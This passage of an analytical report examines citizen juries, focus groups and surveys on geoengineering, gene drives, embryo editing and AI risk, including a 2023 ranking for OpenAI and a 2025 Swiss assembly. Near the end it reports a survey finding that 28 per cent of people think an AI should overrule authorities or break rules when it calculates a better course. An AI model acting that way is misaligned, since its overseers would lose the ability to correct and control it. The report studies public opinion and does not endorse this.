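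Some evidence suggests that discussion itself changed opinions. For the final report, nine jurors chose to write about aerosols and eight about bioenergy. The two groups had rated aerosols alike after the first weekend. By the end, the bioenergy group was more critical of aerosols than before and mostly opposed even research on them, while all nine members of the aerosol group supported research. Opinions evidently shifted in the weeks between, and the way the organisers recruited the jury cannot explain that shift. However, the jurors' choice of group could explain why the two groups moved apart, since some picked aerosols because they found them more troubling. With eight or nine people in a group, two or three strong personalities could also have produced the split.

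The result for bioenergy also gives reason to doubt that the jurors were simply suspicious of all new technology, since that suspicion should have lowered their ratings of both technologies. But 17 jurors are too few to detect a modest difference, so there may still be a small one. As with the American hazard workshops, randomly splitting one pool of volunteers would give a cleaner test.

The Norwich citizens did not become more hostile to geoengineering, and some became cautiously more supportive after the joint workshop. Bellamy and colleagues attribute this to hearing about real research, which made the subject seem less like fantasy, and say that the two specialists did not argue for geoengineering. But both specialists had favoured research beforehand. More information moved people in opposite directions in Norwich and Germany, which suggests that the content and source of the information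 mattered more than the amount.

### Newer evidence on lay and expert views

Later surveys have questioned more people than either study did, but most respondents are new to the subject. CFG's *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* cites surveys in which 75 per cent of Austrians and more than 65 per cent of Britons had never heard of aerosol injection. In America, *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* combined 64 interviews and ten focus groups with a survey of 3,076 people, and found more opposition than support. Participants in Phoenix and Boston in 2018 had mostly supported research with conditions. Deliberation may have made them more favourable, the reverse of the German pattern, but public debate had also changed by the time of the later survey, when social media were full of speculation that governments were secretly controlling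 the weather.

Researchers have also checked experts' beliefs about the public. A team at Aarhus University in Denmark surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries. Members of the team argue on SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, that some common claims about public attitudes began as assumptions in expert and policy debates, or as generalisations from a few well-publicised protests. One claim they list is that most people want a global ban or moratorium. An expert who relies on such claims could badly misjudge public opinion even while agreeing with the public about the technology.

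The widest set of discussions, published in 2024, involved 323 people in 44 focus groups across 22 countries. Participants in poorer countries were more hopeful about solar geoengineering than those in Europe and North America, often because they already felt the effects of heat and crop failure, but they also feared that rich countries would run it for their own benefit. Groups in most countries worried about a technology race, weapons or competing programmes, although the Chinese and Indian groups did not raise these dangers. Nearly all groups wanted a global body to take charge, though many doubted that one could. These fears of conflict are closer to catastrophic risk than most of what the Norwich citizens discussed, but the organisers did not ask how likely conflict was.

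Many focus group participants also supported small outdoor trials because they mistakenly expected the trials to reveal how aerosols would affect different parts of the world. Scientists can use a small trial to learn how particles behave or whether a nozzle works, but they would have to run something close to a full programme for years to measure the effects on rainfall in each region. Lay people and scientists can therefore both support a small trial while expecting very different things from it. The organisers had not explained what trials of different sizes could achieve. A panel given that explanation might withdraw its support or ask for better computer models.

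None of the focus groups proposed a ban, but this is weak evidence that people would reject one, because the organisers asked what should happen before anyone used the technology. Many participants called for public consultation, while others doubted that ordinary people could follow the science or that governments would listen.

A lay panel could also be compared with the officials who would negotiate over solar geoengineering. *Understanding Public and Expert Perspectives on Solar Radiation Modification* (Cherry, Kallbekken and McEvoy, 2025) describes a survey completed by 622 delegates to the United Nations climate conferences in Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh. It asked whether they supported research on aerosols and whether they supported using them in a climate emergency. A lay panel could answer the same two questions before and after deliberating. Because the German jurors made an emergency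 their main exception, comparing answers to the second question would show whether negotiators are more willing than informed citizens to use aerosols when the alternative is a disaster.

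## Gene drives and genome editing before lay panels

A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. As with stratospheric aerosols, one country's decision could affect its neighbours. Unlike aerosol spraying, which a government can stop, a drive keeps spreading in wild animals even if people change their minds about it.

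### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one copy of each to its offspring, chosen at random. If a mosquito with one copy of an ordinary engineered gene mates with a wild one, about half of their offspring inherit it. If those offspring also mate with wild mosquitoes, about a quarter of the next generation carry the gene, and about an eighth of the one after that.

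A gene drive includes instructions for a molecule that cuts DNA. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, this molecule cuts the matching chromosome that lacks the drive, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all of the offspring inherit it, and so do nearly all of their offspring.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a mosquito population carries one copy of a drive, that the copying never fails, that mosquitoes mate at random and that the drive does its carriers no harm. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if both of its parents lacked it. At the start 99 per cent lack it, so 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, of the next generation lack it and 2 per cent carry it. Repeating the calculation gives these percentages of carriers:

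| Generation | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene drive | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 47 | 99 |

Real drives would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails, populations are scattered, and some mosquitoes develop mutations that stop the molecule from cutting. Even so, a few carriers that reached another country could start the spread again there. Researchers could try to overwrite one drive with another, but that would leave engineered DNA in the wild and could not bring back a population that had died out. In *Does Gene Editing in the Wild Require Broad Public Deliberation?*, Gregory Kaebnick calls drives a way to make deliberately invasive genetic changes. He adds that a drive meant for one place might escape, while one meant to spread widely might stay limited.

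Doing nothing is also dangerous. Fishkin cites estimates that mosquitoes kill more than 700,000 people a year, mostly through malaria. Delaying an effective drive by ten years could therefore allow several million deaths. Nobody has a comparable figure for the damage a drive might do, for instance by removing a food source for other species. A panel would have to weigh a large, well-measured annual harm against one that is unmeasured and possibly permanent.

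### Panels that came close

No lay panel chosen by lottery appears to have ruled on the release of a gene drive. The closest public discussions either dealt with modified animals more generally or involved people who were not randomly selected.

In 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned a public dialogue on genetic technologies. *Potential uses for genetic technologies* (Van Mil, Hopkins and Kinsella, 2017) describes three groups of 26 to 29 people that each met twice, three weeks apart. Recruiters used quotas so that each group roughly matched the local population. The London group discussed uses in humans, the Norwich group discussed uses in plants, and the Edinburgh group discussed uses in animals, including mosquitoes modified to reduce the spread of malaria, dengue and Zika.

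Most of the Edinburgh participants who considered the mosquitoes were in favour, provided that poor countries had access and nobody ran the project mainly for profit. Their main worries were that large companies would own the technology, that it would disturb ecosystems, and that mosquitoes would escape the laboratory before they had been tested. A few questioned whether it is right to wipe out a species because it harms people. Two of the specialists at the sessions came from Imperial College London, which leads Target Malaria, a project to develop gene drive mosquitoes for Africa.

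In a survey of about 2,000 British adults that followed, 71 per cent thought it positive to edit animals to prevent human disease, even if this might affect the ecosystem. The question used modified mosquitoes as an example without specifying whether the modification would spread by itself. Some modified mosquitoes are sterile males that cannot pass on their altered genes, and someone could easily accept those but reject a gene drive. The Royal Society brought some of the participants back in 2018, but the follow-up, reported in Hopkins Van Mil's *Human genome editing* (2018), was about editing people, not mosquitoes.

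Residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, had more influence on an actual project. Lyme disease is common there, and ticks often pick it up from white-footed mice. In 2016 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped invent modern gene drives, began asking islanders about releasing mice engineered to be immune, a project called Mice Against Ticks. The discussions took place in open meetings and local steering committees, so participants were self-selected. They led the researchers to use only mouse DNA if possible. This ruled out a gene drive, which needs a cutting molecule from bacteria, though the islanders apparently objected more to foreign DNA than to the risk of a drive reaching the mainland. The researchers planned instead to release large numbers of immune mice in spring, when the wild population is low, and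 rely on ordinary inheritance.

Fishkin describes a deliberative poll on gene drives held in two successive years at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants were students in a science class, not a random sample of the public. Researchers have also held focus groups for a University of California mosquito programme with American military research funding. *California Residents' Perceptions of Gene Drive Systems to Control Mosquito-Borne Disease* presents the focus groups as a way to tell the scientists how residents reacted, though the scientists did not have to act on those reactions.

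### Community agreement in West Africa

Target Malaria has worked for years with villages in Burkina Faso and Mali. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* explains that individual consent is inadequate for releasing modified mosquitoes because they bite anyone nearby. The community therefore has to decide, but researchers often find no guidance on how it should do so or who should speak for it. Target Malaria had devised its own procedure for seeking community agreement to release sterile males, and the workshop considered how to adapt it for a gene drive.

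A village that accepts a gene drive may be deciding for people hundreds of kilometres away whom nobody has asked, whereas sterile male mosquitoes soon disappear from the village that accepts them. *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* (Teem, Ambali and colleagues, 2019) reports on four regional workshops in Africa between 2016 and 2018 that considered how a drive might harm people, animals or the environment. However, the participants were stakeholders rather than a lay panel, and the workshops were meant to prepare formal risk assessments.

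Local agreement also gives a project little protection from national politics. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to stop its work in the country, although the project had never released a gene drive there.

### Denmark in 1987

Denmark's first consensus conference asked a lay panel about gene technology in industry and agriculture, decades before anyone built a gene drive in a mosquito. The panel opposed public funding for genetically engineering animals, and Parliament left such work out of the first national biotechnology research programme. Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology the year before the conference, so the panel was advising politicians who were already wary. The decision was also easy to reverse, since a later parliament could fund the work. Supporters of lay panels still often cite the case as proof that they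 can change policy.

### A jury of patients and relatives

In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met for four days near Cambridge. They had to decide whether the British government should ever consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. An edited embryo's descendants could inherit the change, but only at the ordinary rate of inheritance, so a mistake would spread far more slowly than a gene drive.

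Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) explains that the charity Genetic Alliance UK advertised for jurors through patient groups. From 95 eligible applicants, the organisers chose 24 by drawing random numbers within categories such as sex and ethnicity. Three, all Black British people with inherited blood disorders, fell ill beforehand. Of the 21 who came, seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone who did, and five were other close relatives. Each received £800.

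The jurors heard from scientists, doctors, ethicists, a disability advocate and religious speakers. At the end of the second day, 16 voted yes, two voted no and three did not know. Some then complained that the word "any" made it hard to say no. The complaint was reasonable, because someone who opposes changing the law today can still imagine circumstances in which the government should consider it. In response, the facilitators replaced the yes-or-no vote with an anonymous scale from 0 to 10.

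| Position on the scale | Day three | Day four |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: debate changing the law now, or close to it | 5 | 13 |
| 7–8: consider it, with strong guarantees, or close to it | 11 | 4 |
| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 0–5: undecided or opposed for now | 2 | 2 |

The organisers reported the final result as 17 to 4, but two of the four leaned towards yes. On both days, 19 jurors were on the favourable side of the scale and two were on the unfavourable side, so the last day strengthened existing support without winning over the opponents.

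The jury attached 15 conditions. It said editing should be available only when there is no alternative, for medical conditions identified by a clear framework, and through publicly funded health services. Parents should be free to refuse it without losing support. Insurers should not discriminate against edited people, and nobody should use the technology for enhancement.

### How the choice of jurors changed the risks

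Curato, Parry and van Dijk explain in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* that the organisers wanted to know whether patients were pushing for a change in the law, since clinics would offer them embryo editing first. Choosing patients and relatives as jurors seems to have affected which dangers received attention. In the Royal Society's dialogue, the London group's main concern about editing embryos was that future generations could not consent. When the patients and relatives chose priorities for their recommendations, clarity about consent came last with four votes, while fairness and diversity in decision-making got 18 and equal access to services got 17.

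They also raised dangers that people without such experience might miss. Some feared that as genetic conditions became rarer, support and research for those who still had them would shrink. Others thought that editing out a condition implied that the lives of people with it were worth less. Parents whose children had died often saw this differently from adults living with a condition, and jurors disagreed over what counted as "serious". Curato and colleagues observed that when jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to healthcare, the discussion at their tables often moved on. Some jurors also felt the absence of people with intellectual disabilities.

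The jury said little about technical failure, and its composition does not explain why. The organisers had told jurors to assume that editing would one day be 100 per cent accurate, so that they could concentrate on ethics and society. Jurors still raised safety on the first day. The facilitators later grouped the need to know that editing was safe under wider concerns, and the jurors drew their recommendations mostly from another list. Jurors also asked whether the technology needed international governance but did not make it a priority. Giving the same instruction to a panel on gene drives would exclude the technology's most serious risk from the discussion.

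Choosing affected people for a panel would also be much harder with a gene drive. Families with malaria would be natural choices, and they might well accept some ecological risk to save their children. Farmers and fishers in a neighbouring country with little malaria would have less to gain and could still suffer if the ecosystem changed. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would probably reach a predictable answer.

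### Local consent, a national sample or the whole world

Fishkin would not let any small jury decide whether people should be allowed to do something that may destroy a wild species. He considers that a question of public will, and for that he wants the larger sample of a deliberative poll. He thinks a jury can help judge facts, such as what a release would probably do, although even there an expert panel might deserve more weight. The British jury was small, and its organisers did not poll members before the speakers began, but they had set out to learn what patients thought rather than what the public as a whole wanted.

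Kaebnick, a philosopher at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, starts from a point on which supporters and opponents of gene editing mostly agree. People who live where a release would happen should be able to influence it and to refuse. Kaebnick then asks whether a wider public should deliberate too, and finds several reasons why it should:

- People far away can have a stake in a shared environment, just as Americans who never visit California may care about its redwoods.
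- The questions are new and confusing, and ordinary politics gives them little attention.
- Campaigners on both sides have arguably spread misinformation, which makes comment periods and referendums unreliable guides to opinion.
- The first approved release would set a precedent, after which the debate would be about how to use the technology and no longer about whether to.

The main objection to requiring broad deliberation is that it would cause delay while malaria goes on killing people. Such deliberation is slow and expensive, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it has succeeded. If the requirement proved impossible to meet, it would amount to a ban. Kaebnick also notes that one influential account of liberal democracy centres on freedom and equality, not people's relationship with nature. On that account, broad deliberation would be desirable but not essential.

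Kaebnick concludes that broad deliberation should produce general guidance, for example on whether eliminating a species needs stricter rules than altering one. This partly answers the objection about delay, since a country could settle such principles while scientists were still testing mosquitoes in cages. The case for wide deliberation is stronger for a mosquito drive than for a mustard plant engineered to glow. But wide deliberation does not settle what happens when one country's public approves a drive and its neighbour's does not.

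In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, John Dryzek and colleagues propose putting the general principles to a global citizens' assembly. At least 100 people, recruited around the world by stratified random sampling, would meet for a week or more. They would first consider whether there should be global principles at all. One principle might set out who must help to design field trials, so that rich organisations could not simply use poor countries as test sites. Another might deal with priorities, since a gene drive against Lyme disease could benefit a fairly small number of relatively wealthy people, while one against malaria could help many poor people.

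Dryzek and colleagues argue that an assembly would give global rules some legitimacy without a world parliament, connect scientific knowledge with public values, and offer governments more considered advice than campaigners do. Fishkin's objection about numbers has some force here, because an assembly of 100 would have one member for every 80 million people. The assembly also would not rule on particular local uses, so a village or government facing a release would still have to decide for itself.

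### What became of the global assembly

CSPO's *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing* gave autumn 2021 as the date for the global assembly, which would draw some of its members from earlier national events. Several of those events took place, including an Australian jury in June 2021 and the British jury in 2022. The University of Canberra's *Ordinary Australians at centre of genome editing conversation* (2021) had announced that 24 ordinary citizens would sit on the Australian jury. Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation, describes a plan for between 24 and 100 people to meet for five days and send recommendations to the United Nations, but records no outcome. In early 2024, *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* described the assembly as proposed but not yet implemented,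 and there is no sign that it has met since.

The difficulty of gathering people from many countries cannot fully explain this, because a global assembly on climate change met in 2021. *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that another, with 105 members, began work on the world's food system in January 2026. Campaigners have since proposed one on AI.

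## A thousand Americans rank AI risks for OpenAI, 2023

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about how to make AI safe for the public. Unlike panels on gene drives or stratospheric aerosols, they could try the technology they were discussing. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit founded that year, organised the exercise, with funders including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would join a discussion with some of the participants and respond to the results.

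According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the sample matched the national census on age, sex, income and region. The organisers wanted the ranking to guide evaluations, the tests developers run to see how a model behaves. Evaluations are specific enough for a company to act on, and can be designed for almost any worry. Divya Siddarth, one of the organisation's founders, saw no use in asking the public which evaluations they would design (Andresen, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, 2023). The organisers therefore asked people what worried them and planned to turn the answers into tests themselves.

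### From votes to scores

Participants saw pairs of statements about what to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe" and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add statements for others to vote on. The organisers used All Our Ideas, a free website that Salganik and Levy designed to collect both countable answers, as a questionnaire does, and unexpected ones, as an interview does (*Wiki surveys*, 2012). Because participants must choose between two desirable goals, they can't rate everything as very important.

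The organisers ranked the statements by their wins and losses and called the result a priority score. Salganik and Levy define such a score as the estimated chance, out of 100, that a statement will beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen voter. At its simplest, it is the percentage of contests that a statement wins. Here is an invented example with three statements and 100 votes on each pair:

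| Statement | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Someone can switch the system off | – | 60 | 80 | 140 of 200 = 70 |
| B. Companies obey the law | 40 | – | 70 | 110 of 200 = 55 |
| C. Chatbots do not pretend to be human | 20 | 30 | – | 50 of 200 = 25 |

Now suppose somebody adds statement D, that companies can release whatever they like, and it loses to each of the others by 90 votes to 10. The scores become 77 for A, 67 for B, 47 for C and 10 for D. C's score has nearly doubled, although nobody thinks any better of it. In a pool of more than a hundred statements, adding one changes the other scores by less than a point, but each score still depends on the overall mix of statements it is compared with.

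Like the homeland security rankings, the score also doesn't show how much worse people think one danger is than another. A statement scores 50 if everyone puts it in the middle, or if half the voters put it above everything else and the other half put it below everything else.

All Our Ideas normally lets people vote as often as they like, so a simple count of wins and losses gives the most influence to the people who vote most, even when the participants are representative of the country. Salganik and Levy correct for this with a statistical model that estimates each person's preferences and then averages across people.

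### The top and bottom of the list

The final pool held 136 statements, of which the organisers had written 92 and participants 44. Participants wrote all of the top five:

- People should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because over-reliance on something they do not understand is a huge concern (67).
- There should be enough regulation to make AI a positive for society (66).
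- AI should have controls for checking facts, detecting hate speech and planned violence, and refusing harmful questions (64).
- People should use it to help and not to hurt (64).
- Nobody should use AI for subversive purposes, and its developers should be open about what each part does (63).

If authorship made no difference, participants' statements would fill all five places only about once in 330 tries. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Citizens Foundation, which runs the website, presents the result as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda. But most of the winning statements cover the same ground as the organisers' own, in broader words, and almost nobody would vote against an idea as broad as using AI to help people.

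Salganik and Levy found the same pattern in earlier surveys. Participants supplied eight of the top ten ideas in one for New York City and seven in one for the OECD. They explain that participants submitted far more ideas than the organisers, and that these varied more in quality, so both the best and the worst tended to come from participants. Greater variety might also explain the 2023 result, but greater numbers cannot, since the organisers wrote twice as many statements as the participants. Chance might also explain it, because a statement added late has usually been voted on fewer times, which makes its score less reliable. The website partly corrects for this by showing new statements more often.

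The lowest-scoring statement, at 20, was a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". The next lowest were that AI should be as free to speak as people are (33) and that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" (35). The organisers concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". But participants evidently preferred most other statements to the one proposing the strictest regulation. Some of those who voted against it may have agreed that AI models are dangerous but disliked the proposed remedy.

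### Where takeover came

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. The table lists them from the highest average score to the lowest.

| Place | Category | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (monopolies, arms races, open-source models) | 6 |
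| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of heavy-handed rules) | 3 |

The counts add up to 166, presumably because some statements belong to more than one category.

The "advanced AI" category covered systems that take over or develop survival instincts. Of the 15 categories, 11 were about the risks themselves and four were about how to handle them. Advanced AI ranked third among the 11, behind misuse and unreliable performance and ahead of discrimination, unemployment, copyright and child safety. All the statements outside the top five and bottom five, including every one about a takeover, scored between 37 and 63, so many of the gaps between adjacent scores must be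 tiny.

Sixth place is a poor measure of how much people worried about losing control of AI. The first category, oversight, includes statements about whether people can control and monitor AI systems, so a voter who feared a takeover could sensibly choose one of those over a statement describing the takeover itself. Other catastrophes are spread across the list. Misuse includes biological weapons as well as scams and hate speech, and ecosystem includes arms races between developers. These categories therefore cannot show how participants weighed catastrophes against everyday harms.

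The organisers' main finding was that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but the format favours this result. Regulation and oversight are remedies for every danger on the list, so people who mainly fear fraud and people who mainly fear AI takeover both have a reason to vote for them, while a statement about fraud attracts mainly the first group.

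The finding on over-reliance also depends heavily on one statement, which also covers the need for public understanding. Cognitive impact, the category for harm to skills such as critical thinking, ranked twelfth, and a statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or partners scored only 37.

### Voting without a briefing

The exercise was much closer to a survey than an assembly, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* presents it as one of a series of assemblies that bring public input into decisions about AI. Most participants read no briefing, heard no experts and never discussed the statements with anyone. They had no estimate of how likely a takeover was or how many people it might harm. Someone who voted for a statement about disinformation over one about takeover may have thought takeover impossible or only less pressing, and the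 vote would be the same in either case. Participants could judge false answers from their own use of chatbots but had no experience of an AI system seizing power, which probably led them to rank everyday harms higher.

Members of the small groups that ranked hazards for homeland security may have gone along with the rest. Voting individually has an advantage here, because All Our Ideas shows the results on a separate screen and people can vote without seeing what others think.

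Only six participants went on to talk with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first few people who had volunteered, after speaking to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available. The conversation came after the vote, so it could not change the ranking.

Participants did express a fear that was split across the risk categories. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and worried about losing the ability to think independently. Another expected that AI would eventually make every decision better than people do, that governments would come to rely on it, and that this would "make us lose control over our life". The speaker added that this might be better, but found it frightening. Losing control in this way would not require a machine to rebel. The organisers treated it as over-reliance, though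 if the loss were permanent it would come close to Ord's wider definition of existential risk.

### The statements that moderators removed

The organizer of a survey on All Our Ideas decides which of the participants' ideas others see. New York City approved 244 of 464, rejecting those that officials considered inappropriate or duplicates. The Collective Intelligence Project set its rules in advance and also removed nonsense, irrelevant remarks and statements that it "could not action on". Its example of a statement it could not act on was that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL".

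The organisers wanted the results to inform concrete decisions, and no test of a language model can settle whether anyone should build one. OpenAI was also very unlikely to shut down because of a poll, so a vote on doing so might have given participants a false impression of their influence. Andresen, writing for OpenAI's online forum, adds that delaying the technology indefinitely seems neither feasible nor advisable. But that is a judgment about AI policy, and some participants plainly disagreed.

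The rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the exercise. The organisers found that the leading concerns went beyond evaluations, and they ended up making recommendations to companies and also to governments, which can act on a call to stop. They also kept the most permissive statement, which called for getting rid of regulations, although OpenAI has no power to repeal a law. That statement came last, and the organisers used the result as part of their evidence that people reject a "Wild West". Participants had no chance to vote on the most restrictive position.

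The ranking therefore cannot show how many Americans wanted AI development to stop. There may have been few. The low score for regulating AI like nuclear weapons suggests that a ban would have done badly too, but this is weak evidence because a ban is a different remedy. The organisers give one example of a removed statement and no count, so it is unclear how often participants called for a stop unprompted. In the American forums on solar geoengineering, participants could choose an option of no research at all. The organisers could similarly have let participants vote on stopping AI, and OpenAI could still have explained why it disagreed with anyone who supported that.

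### Six recommendations and OpenAI's reply

The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies monitor the effects of AI after its release, test for over-reliance, show that they enforce their rules on misuse, share data on how people use their models, and explain the technology in plain language. It also recommended permanent forums for public input. None of the six recommendations was about takeover, although the organisers suggested testing models for power-seeking in their notes on the categories. They also used the public's ranking to argue that a company should look beyond the most extreme dangers, and criticised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules, for covering national security threats and security vulnerabilities but not the monitoring of scams, disinformation and hate speech.

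In its reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It cited existing work, including grants to ten teams experimenting with public input, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, though it is unclear whether their votes counted in the ranking.

OpenAI took part and responded, as it had promised. It did not answer the recommendations one by one or set any deadlines. The organisers had said that the results would inform decisions about when to release models, but OpenAI did not mention changing any release criteria in its reply.

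### Global surveys since 2025

In February 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project launched Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys with about 1,000 people in each round. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* is too generous in calling the participants a representative sample of the globe. In *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), Konya and Hadfield, who works for the organisation, scored seven rounds on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the world's population. The samples averaged 0.99 for sex and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for country, sex and age combined, where the best possible sample of 1,000 would score about 0.79. In the sixth round, a majority of participants used AI every day, which suggests that the samples also lean towards enthusiasts.

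The main findings from 2025 are about trust, jobs, companionship and emotional reliance. The surveys also covered control over AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes situations, even if it works more slowly. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Most participants wanted everyday control over a tool, but their answers do not show whether they expect AI to escape control altogether.

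Another question was more relevant to the fear of a takeover. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent thought that an AI should overrule the authorities or break established rules when it calculates that a different course is better. This need not conflict with the demand for permission, since people may want an agent to ask before spending their money and still be happy for it to overrule officials they distrust. But the question describes an AI that has found a better outcome, so somebody could answer yes and still be terrified of an AI whose calculations are wrong or serve some other goal, which is what those who fear a takeover expect.

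## Panels on AI in Switzerland and the United States, 2025

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days deciding which problems of AI mattered most and what to do about them. Unlike most of the Americans who ranked statements for OpenAI in 2023, they were briefed and discussed the issues first, and they did not work from a preset list. That same autumn, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran several deliberative polls on AI with agendas fixed in advance. If a danger is missing from the Swiss proposals, the members had at least some chance to include it, whereas participants in the Stanford polls could mostly judge only what the organisers presented.

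### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The AI centre at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lottery, designed and ran the meetings. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter inviting them to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would give up two weekends. About one in ten (734 people) answered, and 177 of those volunteered.

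The organisers drew members at random from the volunteers, weighting each person's chance of selection to bring the group close to the population on age, sex, education and political outlook. They replaced anyone who dropped out in the same way. People with a university-level education made up 44 per cent of respondents and 49 per cent of volunteers, but 37.5 per cent of the final 40 members. The draw had less effect on the share from the political right, which was 11 per cent of respondents, 7 per cent of volunteers and only 8 per cent of members. The organisers did not balance the group by attitude to AI. They suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little about it from answering the questionnaire.

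### From eight groups of issues to 20 proposals

On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Salathé also covered open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the lower house of parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that campaigns for more technological expertise in Swiss politics.

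After the talks, members discussed their hopes and worries in small groups, wrote these up as issues and voted on which they preferred. They ended the first weekend with eight groups of related issues. Two weeks later, they had to reduce the eight to five, so they merged some that overlapped and set one aside as a separate theme, though they could still use parts of it elsewhere. EPFL AI Center does not name that theme.

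Five working groups then took one issue each and wrote objectives for it. On the last day they drafted proposals, some for society and some for politicians. The whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose, and corrected the wording. The format allowed two proposals per issue for each audience, or 20 in total, but the English translation has only 19 numbered proposals.

The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible use. Members asked for a new federal office for AI and an independent body to audit good practice. They also wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

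### The missing proposal

In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The table shows this concern alongside the other five the organisers asked about, with the proposals that best match each.

| Concern | Very or extremely concerned (%) | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81 | A federal task force on cybercrime; public courses on scams |
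| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77 | A label that certifies human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65 | Courses on data protection; audits of good practice |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63 | Nothing directly |
| Job losses | 59 | A levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; retraining; changes to unemployment insurance |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50 | Nothing directly, though an ethics audit could cover it |

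The assembly addressed control in its preamble, which the organisers compiled from remarks that members made at the end. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", members rejected AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide autonomously. The preamble does not specify which decisions, what limits or who should impose them. It also warns at length about dependency and the loss of human contact, so members were probably thinking more of people gradually handing over their choices than of a system escaping its operators. One of the Americans who talked to OpenAI in 2023 had described much the same fear. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short public summary, lists "meaningful human control" among the central themes of the 20 proposals, which overstates its role because none of them requires it.

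All 40 members had rated this concern in the questionnaire before the first meeting, so they cannot have left out the subject because they had never heard of it. The lottery is also unlikely to have picked mostly unworried people by chance. If the 40 had been a simple random draw from the respondents, the chance that fewer than half of them shared the concern would have been about 3 per cent. But they came from the quarter of respondents who volunteered, and people who want to spend four days at an AI centre may be less afraid of AI than others. EPFL AI Center compares the respondents, volunteers and members by education and politics but not by how worried they were, so it remains possible that the volunteers were less worried from the start.

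The talks are a more likely influence. Loss of control is not among the topics that the EPFL AI Center lists for them, and none of the speakers it names came to argue that AI might threaten humanity. Salathé, who gave the introductory lecture and spoke on both days of the first weekend, helps to run the centre that hosted the assembly. In one proposal, members ask for lasting public funding for AI research and give as examples EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to develop. Members may have had their own good reasons for this, since survey respondents trusted universities far more than technology companies to develop AI responsibly (57 per cent against 10). In an exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that went up to 11. This rating is good evidence that nobody pushed them, but it does little to show that the talks were balanced, because it is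 hard for members to notice an argument that no speaker made.

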